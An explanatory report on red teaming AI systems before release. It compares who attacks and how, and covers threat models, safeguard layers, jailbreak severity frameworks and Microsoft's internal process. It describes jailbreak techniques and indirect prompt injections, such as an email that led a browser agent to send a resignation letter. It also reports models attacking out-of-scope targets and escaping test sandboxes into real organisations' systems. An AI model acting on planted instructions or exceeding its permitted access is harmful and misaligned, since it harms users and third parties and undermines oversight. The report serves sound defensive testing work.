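# Red teaming AI systems before release: internal, external, community and automated testing compared

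## What red teaming is, and four ways to organise it

Red teaming an AI system means making planned attacks on it to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards in time to fix them. In May 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two products that OpenAI had not yet released, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers found settings that let malicious content pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product to close those gaps, and the testers tried again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this testing continued through both releases that summer and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to evade the full moderation system, and they triggered many warnings while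 developing the attack.

### The definition and its borders

Published definitions of red teaming agree on its core but differ on its scope. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes it as a structured search, by people or by AI, for the risks that a new system may pose. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", mostly carried out by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. In *What is Red Teaming?*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, extends the search to data, infrastructure and applications, and includes re-running tests after a fix. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes the narrower view that red teaming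 only attempts to measure security and that improving it is separate work.

In this report, red teaming means structured adversarial testing that looks for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards in an AI system. The testing is structured because testers work within an agreed scope and record what they try, and adversarial because they choose each move to make the system fail.

A fixed benchmark uses the same questions for every system, regardless of its replies, so an evaluator can score the answers and compare this year's model with last year's. A red teamer adapts to the replies, dropping attacks that fail and pursuing those that partly work. Anthropic, in a memo on its 2022 red-teaming study, called the method "dynamic, adaptable, and oftentimes interactive". Evaluators often use both benchmarks and red teaming. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) scored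 OpenAI's newest flagship model on sets of difficult biology questions and had virologists probe by hand what it knew and what it was willing to answer.

Red teaming also supplies material for benchmarks. Once an attack has worked, the developer can store it and run it against every later version as a regression test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Rerunning old jailbreaks shows whether a fixed vulnerability has returned, and the new search can find vulnerabilities nobody knew about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, has separate headings for static jailbreak tests and for attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation.

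A capability evaluation measures what a system can do at its best, so the evaluator removes obstacles. Developers often supply a helpful-only model, one without safety training, for this purpose. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute switched off the cyber safeguards and had three OpenAI models try to find their own way into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The results therefore don't show how well the public product's protections hold. SecureBio's work measures both capability and protection on a single task, evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. A variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, a measure of capability, while the variants with full production safeguards refused every request, which shows the effect of the protections. CSET observes that people often use "red teaming"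 and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, so readers of test results have to check which of the two a number describes.

Some tests are borderline cases of red teaming. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the permitted area. The model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers designed the scenario to elicit misconduct but did not ask for it. Most participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop held that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners use the term more loosely, and this exercise qualifies under their usage.

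The last related practice is conventional penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a particular network or machine. An AI red teamer usually has legitimate access already, often through the same chat window customers use, and tries to make the system give an answer or take an action that its developer has ruled out. Testing an AI system that can operate a computer requires both skills. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its team at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use, but then combined them with a hijacking of the agent itself. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using in that session and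 pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but CAISI had found them after the product's release.

### What the testers attack

Testers can target the model, the safeguards around it, or an agent that uses the model to act. Suppose a company offers schoolchildren a homework helper that may explain a subject but may not write their essays. If the company has trained the model to refuse requests for a finished essay, the refusal is a model-level safeguard. If separate software also checks each answer before the student sees it and blocks anything that looks like an essay, the check is a system-level safeguard. This kind of software is called a classifier, and it is usually a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or harmful. System-level safeguards can also include monitoring accounts over time and suspending those that repeatedly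 try to get prohibited answers.

A pupil who asks the helper outright for an essay is refused, but another gets one by asking it to play a teacher dictating a sample answer. The second pupil has used a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. If the same opening works for any assignment in any subject, it is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The difference can affect who gets paid in a red-teaming challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week in February 2025 when 339 participants attacked a demonstration version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams earned $55,000 for universal jailbreaks, near-universal ones or several separate ones. The techniques HackerOne lists include role-play and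 replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

A jailbreak that gets past the model may still fail at the classifier, so it matters which layer a tester has beaten. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's safeguards as trained refusals, then system-level classifiers, then detection after the fact. SecureBio tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the biological classifiers switched off, and an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The versions with production safeguards had always refused every request because the outer layer blocked them, so a tester who saw only those versions would have missed the weakness in the model itself. That weakness was still worth fixing, because a jailbreak can defeat a classifier and a developer may switch one off for trusted customers.

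The product around a model can also create risks. When Microsoft prepared Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4, more than 20 of its experts first probed the raw model without any added protections. More than 50 then attacked the application in weekly rounds, with the protections in place. Although they already had a list of risks from the first exercise, they found new ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum. CSET explains that an application may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and testing the language model alone cannot reveal failures in those exchanges.

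Agents make this problem more serious because they read material from strangers and can act on it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read while working, hoping the agent will obey them. The victim is the user, who would be the attacker in an ordinary jailbreak. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration attack on the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a letter of resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took its instructions as genuine, and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

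An attacker can plant such instructions in attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts or any web page the agent may open. In response, OpenAI trained the agent's model against the new class of attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, and the updated defences then flagged the planted email, as the trade news site TechInformed reported.

### Where the practice comes from

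The name comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", and cybersecurity adopted it for exercises that imitate a real attacker. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) also traces the practice to hacking and content moderation, which shaped how technology companies came to enlist ordinary users as testers. OpenAI has used outside red teamers for its leading models since early 2022, when it engaged experts to test the image generator DALL-E 2. They found "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, as Ahmad and colleagues recount, and OpenAI reinforced those defences before release. That August the company began recruiting 41 researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. Google DeepMind had by then used one language model to attack another, generating some 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot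 version of its Gopher model. Anthropic's first published studies relied on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks; by July 2023 it was also examining risks to national security, as its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) shows. Within a few years red teaming had become routine at the largest companies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on work with more than 100 products at Microsoft.

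In June 2024 Anthropic published an overview of its red-teaming methods. *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) lists the four approaches it described: using language models to attack other models, testing across several media such as text and images, expert testing in particular domains, and open-ended general testing, which includes crowdsourced efforts and public events. The list is a fair inventory, but it classifies tests by several criteria at once. An expert who tests how a model handles images fits two categories, and the list doesn't show whether that expert works for the developer.

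### Who attacks, and how

A simpler way to classify red teaming is by who carries out the attack and whether they do it by hand or by machine. Ahmad and colleagues make the same two distinctions, separating internal from external teams and manual, automated and mixed methods from one another. They mention public challenges alongside their external testers, but here the public has its own row because a developer chooses its outside experts but not who takes part in an open challenge.

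| Who attacks | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Microsoft's experts in their weekly rounds on Bing Chat | OpenAI's automated attacker against the Atlas browser agent |
| Chosen outsiders | SecureBio's virologists questioning GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI's automated attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards |
| The public | Participants typing their own attacks in an open challenge | Participants running attack software of their own, where the rules allow it |

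Three of the four common approaches correspond to rows in this table. Internal red teaming is the top row, external the middle and community the bottom. The fourth, automated red teaming, is the right-hand column, whoever runs the software, so an exercise can be, for example, both internal and automated. When people say "internal" or "external" without qualification, they usually mean manual testing.

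Few testers now work without software, so red teaming counts as automated when software both generates the attacks and scores the results. The scorer is called the judge, and in manual red teaming a person fills that role. CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself, but the exercise counts as manual because people directed the search and decided what to try. OpenAI also uses a mixed method, in which people write a first set of attacks and software produces many more on the same pattern.

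Three arrangements seem to fall between the rows of the table. An invitation-only bounty is external red teaming, because the developer picks the participants and makes an agreement with them. Like any bug bounty, it pays for each reported weakness that meets stated conditions. If the developer opened the same bounty to everyone, it would become community red teaming, even with the same prizes and conditions.

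A contractor that runs an automated attacker for a developer is doing both external and automated red teaming. This combination is ordinary. OpenAI, for example, uses outside experts for both manual and automated testing. Whether testing is external or internal depends on who operates the attacker, not who built it, so if the developer's own engineers run software bought from the contractor, the testing is internal.

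Paid crowdworkers are the hardest to place because they work for a fee under set terms, as outside experts do. But the developer, or a platform acting for it, recruits them through an open call and accepts anyone who meets some general requirements, rather than choosing individuals for what they know. That puts them in the bottom row, on the manual side. If the developer chooses a crowdworker to test medical answers because of their nursing qualification, that person belongs in the row above.

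## Deciding what to test and what counts as a finding

Whoever carries out the attacks, the developer first has to decide what to look for. Planning is the first of eight phases in the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a software-security foundation. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, five at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. Broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that a broad aim would make testers explore more widely, but some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

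### The threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who might cause which harm with the system, by what steps and with what resources. Take a coding agent, which writes programs and runs them on the customer's computer. "Someone might use it for hacking" is too vague to test. A more useful threat model describes a criminal gang whose members have ordinary programming skills but can't discover new software flaws themselves. They use the agent to find a flaw in a hospital's booking system and exploit it. Testers then know whom to imitate and where the agent's help would matter.

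For cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies name the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, then identify the stages at which the attacker would need AI or gain a lot from it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also covers what the attacker already has and how the model changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise of the attack. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call the difference harmful capability uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. An attacker can already download free scanners, so an agent that only repeats what those scanners find provides no uplift.

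Testing the language model alone can't settle every part of this scenario because, as CSET points out, the uplift an attacker gets also depends on the network under attack.

A general-purpose system will have far more threat models than anyone has time to test, so the developer has to rank them. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, the security company Irregular's scheme for judging cyber requests, offers a reasonable set of factors to start with. It combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, and considers how widely it could spread, how soon it would occur, and whether anyone could reverse it or would notice it. CSET warns that the developer's predictions about its own product shape both the ranking and the choice of testers, so the testers tend to have the same blind spots as the ranking.

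Habit can distort the ranking too. Of 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would accept in any context, such as leaking private data. They consider this effort misdirected, but their disputed category also includes bomb-making instructions, so not all the harms in it are minor. To test for disputed harms, testers mainly need to agree on definitions before they start.

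For a product with a narrow purpose, it may be easier to list what the system is allowed to do than what it must not do. CSET suggests closely restricting what a system may do and using red teaming to work out where the limits should lie. That would suit a homework helper for schoolchildren better than a coding agent, which has too many legitimate uses to list.

### Which version to test

The developer then decides which version of the system to give the testers. The three usual ones answer different questions.

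| Version | Question it answers | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | What could someone do with this model if it never refused? | How hard it is to get past the safeguards |
| Safety-trained, classifiers off | How well do the model's own refusals hold? | Whether the outer layer would have stopped the attack |
| Full production safeguards | What can an attacker get from the product as customers will use it? | Which layer stopped an attack, and what the model could do without it |

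If the helpful-only coding agent can't find the flaw in the booking system, even after testers have tried hard to help it, the gang's scenario is probably not worth much more of their time. If it can, the developer knows that the safeguards matter, but not whether they work. If the production version never finds the flaw, the model may still be capable of finding it, because a classifier may have blocked every attempt. Production safeguards can also hide weak refusals, as they did with an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

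Separate tests of the layers can't establish the production result either. Suppose the model's refusals fail against 10% of attacks, and the classifier, tested alone, misses 10% of the same attacks. The share that gets through both layers could be anywhere from zero, if no attack gets past both, to 10%, if the same attacks get past both. It is 1%, the product of the two rates, only if the layers fail independently. An attacker who can adjust an attack until it beats both layers will raise the figure.

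"Production" can also mean several things. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for a small group of trusted partners. In an earlier document, Anthropic described letting some users work with models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. A clean result for the guarded product doesn't show what these exempt users can do. When a cyber request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and then passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a tester who records only the final answer would be scoring the wrong model.

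Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by the end of that month it had added a cyber classifier that blocked more requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change to the biology classifier, which then blocked far fewer harmless requests than at launch. Launch-week results for cyber and biology no longer describe the product, so each finding should include the date and the version of each safeguard.

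CSET proposes testing versions with and without safeguards side by side to learn what the safeguards contribute. It also suggests comparing the prompts needed to defeat different versions by edit distance, the number of character or word changes needed to turn one text into another. If last year's attack works again after two changed words, the new safeguard has added little. Edit distance is a rough measure, since a small change may take weeks to find, but it gives the developer more information than knowing only that both versions passed.

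### The attacker's budget and the definition of a violation

A failed attack means little unless the reader knows how hard the attacker tried. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. The research papers differed just as much in what they assumed an attacker can do. Some allowed only typed prompts, while others allowed tampering with the training data or having the computing power to search for attacks automatically.

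One way to compare such attackers is by their budget. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. The developer of the coding agent could likewise give its testers ordinary customer accounts, $5,000 and two weeks.

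The attacker's knowledge is harder to specify because it comes in two kinds. An attacker may know a lot about getting round a language model's refusals and little about breaking into networks, or the reverse, so the scope should cover both. It should also specify whether testers may see information that customers can't, such as the classifier's score for each attempt. That information helps testers find successful attacks faster, but the results then understate the effort an outsider would need.

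The testers also need to know what counts as success. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which professional security testers do every day but criminals do too. They should allow many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and are not meant to block benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw. In practice they block many harmless requests, because Anthropic sets them to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin.

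Getting past the classifier is not always a violation, because a jailbreak may reach only the safety margin, where the classifier blocks output the developer would have been content to allow. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities only if other companies' widely available models can't easily find them. To decide whether such a result is a violation, a tester has to give those models the same task.

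Even "universal" needs a definition. Anthropic has used it for a technique that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions within one domain. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, applies it to added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A technique that works throughout cyber offence but not in chemistry meets Anthropic's definition but might not meet the broader one. A developer that pays bounties or delays releases over universal jailbreaks should say in advance which definition it is using.

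### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Once testers have found a violation, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. In June 2026, after a reported jailbreak had led the US government to put Fable 5 under export controls, Anthropic proposed a common severity framework, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It applies to cyber jailbreaks and scores each one on four axes:

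- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks or targets the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

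The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

Here are two invented findings about the coding agent. In the first, a contractor spends the full two weeks getting the agent to explain a flaw in one old version of a booking program. The explanation would save a beginner a few days' work, but an expert would have found the flaw with existing tools. The method takes dozens of careful attempts and doesn't work on any other program. In the second, a tester copies a short text that users of the developer's previous model have been sharing on a forum and pastes it before each task. The agent then writes expert-quality attack code for nearly every task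 on the list, usually on the first try.

| Axis | Narrow finding | Universal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low: helps beginners only | 4, the highest score: expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | 0: works on a single vulnerability | High: works on nearly every task |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: many skilled attempts | High: works at the first try |
| Discoverability | 0: a trusted tester has kept it confidential | Full score: already public |

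The narrow finding ends up near the bottom of the scale, and the universal one belongs at the top. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports an example close to the universal finding from Anthropic's own list, which Anthropic rates CJS-4. It is a prompt, already circulating in public, that switches off the model's caution for many kinds of attack.

The developer can log the narrow finding, add it to the regression tests and fix it in the next planned update without moving the launch date. The universal finding should stop the launch until engineers have a fix and testers have attacked it with both the original text and variants. For a model already on sale, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. Treating every finding that way would have drawbacks. For example,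 the cyber classifier that Anthropic added in June blocked a bypass the company considered minor, but it also made false alarms more common in routine coding.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the narrow technique exposed a serious, previously unknown flaw in software that half the world's hospitals use, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another open finding.

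The level also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have given attackers something no other tool could. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same finding today would be scored CJS-0. A developer that stores old findings therefore has to rescore them from time to time, as other companies' models improve.

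The discoverability score suits released products better than unreleased ones. Before launch, many of the people who find new jailbreaks are testers bound to secrecy, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, even though a customer could still find it a week after release. In pre-release testing, it makes more sense to score how easily an outsider could rediscover a technique.

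Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) objects that the four axes omit the setting. The same jailbreak can do more harm in an agent that acts by itself on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter points to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Organisations long used it to decide what to fix first, although it took no account of whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach it. The coding agent's developer can address much of this objection by stating in the threat model what the agent can access, and by raising the severity level where the axes understate the danger.

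The newsletter also doubts that the companies whose models are scored should own the standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. That would spread ownership across the industry, but the Forum's members are still the developers. Ownership matters because people dispute the ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says that developers listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update the safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of those developers before release. A shared scale gives both sides the same questions to argue over, but it doesn't settle who makes the final decision.

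### Scoring the request apart from the answer

Anthropic's framework rates techniques, but testers also have to judge hundreds or thousands of individual conversations. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI does this when it tests models for clients. Before testing starts, the team writes down what it will cover, which is eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. It also writes scoring rules, because without them two reviewers can disagree about whether anything went wrong in the same conversation.

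Graders first score what the user asked for, before reading the answer, because the same prompt looks innocent beside a harmless answer and malicious beside a dangerous one. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user who received an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who received working code only has to find a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so splitting a tool into three innocent-looking pieces doesn't lower the score. Claiming to be a penetration tester doesn't lower it either.

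The two scores together determine whether a finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give for its response to count as a failure. Providing a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked for it to check their own code, but a critical one if the user has named a target.

That second case could get a very different rating under Anthropic's framework. If free scanners do the same job, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. Both ratings can be right, because helping someone who has announced a victim is a fault in the model's judgement even if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A developer can use Scale's grade to decide what to retrain and Anthropic's level to decide which findings are urgent.

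Scale's own figures are some evidence of how much help is available elsewhere. In September 2026 it gave six models 1,849 single-message misuse prompts. An automated judge, which can make mistakes, marked an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, a model that anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. Because the set of prompts was fixed, these rates don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts. They also don't show whether the downloadable model's answers were as good as a jailbroken leading model's would be, which is what capability gain depends on.

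Under Scale's method, a model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request. Testers write one topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Without such a rule, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, even though most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders. Fable 5's safety margin would produce failures under this rule, because Anthropic chose to frustrate some legitimate users in order to miss fewer attacks. Other evaluators have begun to count both errors. Scale Labs measured refusals on 2,390 real interactions from a student competition in defending computer networks, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. For the coding agent, the developer should set limits on both wrongful refusals and violations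 and apply them to the same version, so that one team can't meet its target by making the other miss its own.

### The result that would delay release

The last entry in the plan is the result that would stop the launch. For the coding agent it might read: "We will not release if, within the agreed budget, one technique gets working attack code from the production version on more than a tenth of the listed tasks." The fraction is a matter of judgement, and it is much easier to debate before anyone knows the results. The plan should also include the name of the person who decides and what happens if the testers run out of time.

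Many companies still lack such a rule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and fail to make clear who has the authority to decide.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024 whether red teaming was a reliable safeguard or "security theater", which mainly reassures people. They found little agreement on its purpose, who took part, what testers could use or what was reported. Some of the six exercises they examined had a single round of testing, while others used early results to choose what to test next. Organisations published examples of the harmful behaviour from only three exercises, including all 38,961 attacks from one of them. None disclosed the full cost of an exercise. Outsiders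 often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems testers found. All six exercises found problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result.

In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and Feffer and colleagues want developers to keep doing it. They use the word "theatre" only for the habit of offering red teaming, loosely defined, as the answer to every worry a regulator might have. As a remedy, they supply a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise.

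A written scope like the coding agent's covers most of the questions for the first two stages, including the version and its safeguards, the threat model, the threshold of acceptable risk, and the testers' access and resources. Readers can then see what the exercise was for and whether the results met its own standard, which was impossible for much of what Feffer and colleagues surveyed.

Exact instructions have a drawback, since testers who follow them may miss a danger that nobody listed. Feffer and colleagues recognise this trade-off. When Microsoft tested Bing Chat, the second round of attacks found risks that were not on the first round's list, which is a reason to reserve some hours for testing without a target. The scope should also list the harms that the team knowingly left out, so that nobody mistakes an untested area for a safe one.

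A written scope helps less in the third stage, after the testing. It can name who will fix a problem and who will check the fix, but it can't make them act. Feffer and colleagues observe that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. If the scope stays inside the company, the public also can't compare the plan with the results.

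A developer can even use the scope to turn red teaming into a test for show, by choosing an unskilled attacker, an afternoon of testing and a definition of violation that almost nothing meets. The test would be precise and repeatable, and the system would be nearly certain to pass. Publishing the scope with the results at least lets outsiders see how easy the test was. Someone outside the product team should also approve the scope before testing, when there is still a chance to make the test harder.

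## Testing by the developer's own red team

A developer's employees can attack a system while their colleagues are still building it. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group of specialists independent of the product teams, tests the models and products that the company classes as high-risk. Product teams generally test the rest, using tools and guidance from the specialists, and Microsoft reviews that testing before launch, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

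The specialists concentrate on the most prominent products. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, wrote in SC Media that it had tested every flagship product in Microsoft's Copilot line of AI assistants and every release of the company's Phi models. The team ran 67 operations in 2024, the news site DIGIT reported, and more than 100 in 2025. But Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but most of those products and features must have relied on their builders' own testing.

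### From first access to retest

Early access lets testers attack the parts of a system separately. Microsoft's staff first tested MAI-Image-1, an image generator the company launched in autumn 2025, without any filters. The model produced some harmful pictures, especially in response to jailbreaks, and the staff used these results as a baseline for judging each filter they then switched on.

The next stage is exploratory probing. Drawing on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's specialists up to October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it. Testers ask what the system can do and where people will use it. A large model may understand a request disguised in an unusual encoding while a small one may not, so trying that attack on the small model could waste time. The same model poses more risk when it summarises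 patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

Testers also need a secure place to probe an agent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three occasions on which a Claude model reached the internet during a test involving an outside company's environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

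When a tester gets a harmful answer, they next need to reproduce it. A generative model can respond differently to the same request, so one bad answer doesn't show how often the failure happens. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's specialists sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty tries are enough to reveal a strong bias, but they have about a 60% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a hundred. For the image generator MAI-Image-2, staff looked through more than 2,000 pictures. A very small number seemed potentially harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Further tests produced such pictures only sporadically, so the staff treated them as random variation.

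Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces harmful content, testers may not know why it worked or which other prompts would work too. Conventional security flaws are usually easier to reproduce and explain.

The finding then goes to whoever can fix it. The people who train the model can change what it learns, and the people who build the safeguards can add or adjust a filter. Microsoft's specialists only identify risks, while the product teams have the resources to fix them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes a similar division of duties in conventional security, where the red team must demonstrate the weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the organisation must work with the team on a remedy. According to the same paper, AI red teams often have no explicit arrangement for holding either side to these duties.

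A fix can cause new problems, which is one reason to retest. While checking MAI-Image-1 for risks to children, staff noticed that a harmless request, such as one for people jumping on a trampoline, could produce images of children nobody had asked for. They made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block more innocent pictures. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. They suggest that attackers and defenders working together continuously may do better than a single round. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft has since released RAMPART, a tool that turns red-team findings into regression tests.

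### How Microsoft models an attack

Microsoft's specialists describe every attack in five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness they exploit, and the impact. For example, a scammer might use an indirect prompt injection in an email to make someone's AI assistant show a malicious link. The assistant is the system, the scammer is the actor, and the injection is the method. The weakness is that language models often fail to tell instructions from data, and the impact, if the user clicks, could be stolen data or malware. Separating the parts helps because one attack may exploit several weaknesses, and a single weakness may need more than one fix.

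The actor in a test can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Two of their five case studies involve ordinary or vulnerable users.

| System | Whom the testers imitated | What they did or found |
|---|---|---|
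| Model that reads text and images | A user seeking help with illegal activity | It usually refused typed requests but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image |
| Leading language model | A scammer | They jailbroke it and connected it to speech software, creating a demonstration of an automated spoken scam |
| Chatbot | A person in distress | They held conversations about bereavement, mental health and self-harm to see how it responded |
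| Image generator | An average user | They asked for people in everyday situations without stating their gender, then labelled the results |
| Video-processing application | An intruder | Outdated video software let a specially made file reach the application's internal resources |

The flaw in the last case wasn't in an AI model, and Microsoft fixed it by updating the video software and cutting that component off from the network. A team that knew only how to get around a model's refusals would probably have missed it. Microsoft chose the five cases to illustrate its method, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

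### Why simple attacks often worked

Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to an input will push it towards a forbidden answer. They need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Microsoft's specialists found that basic techniques often worked just as well and sometimes better. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool an automated detector of phishing, the use of fake sites to steal passwords. The pages' makers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

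A whole product also gives an attacker targets that a model alone lacks, such as internal functions and private user data. In one operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of functions inside an application. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the application write a program that called those functions. Running the program let them extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand.

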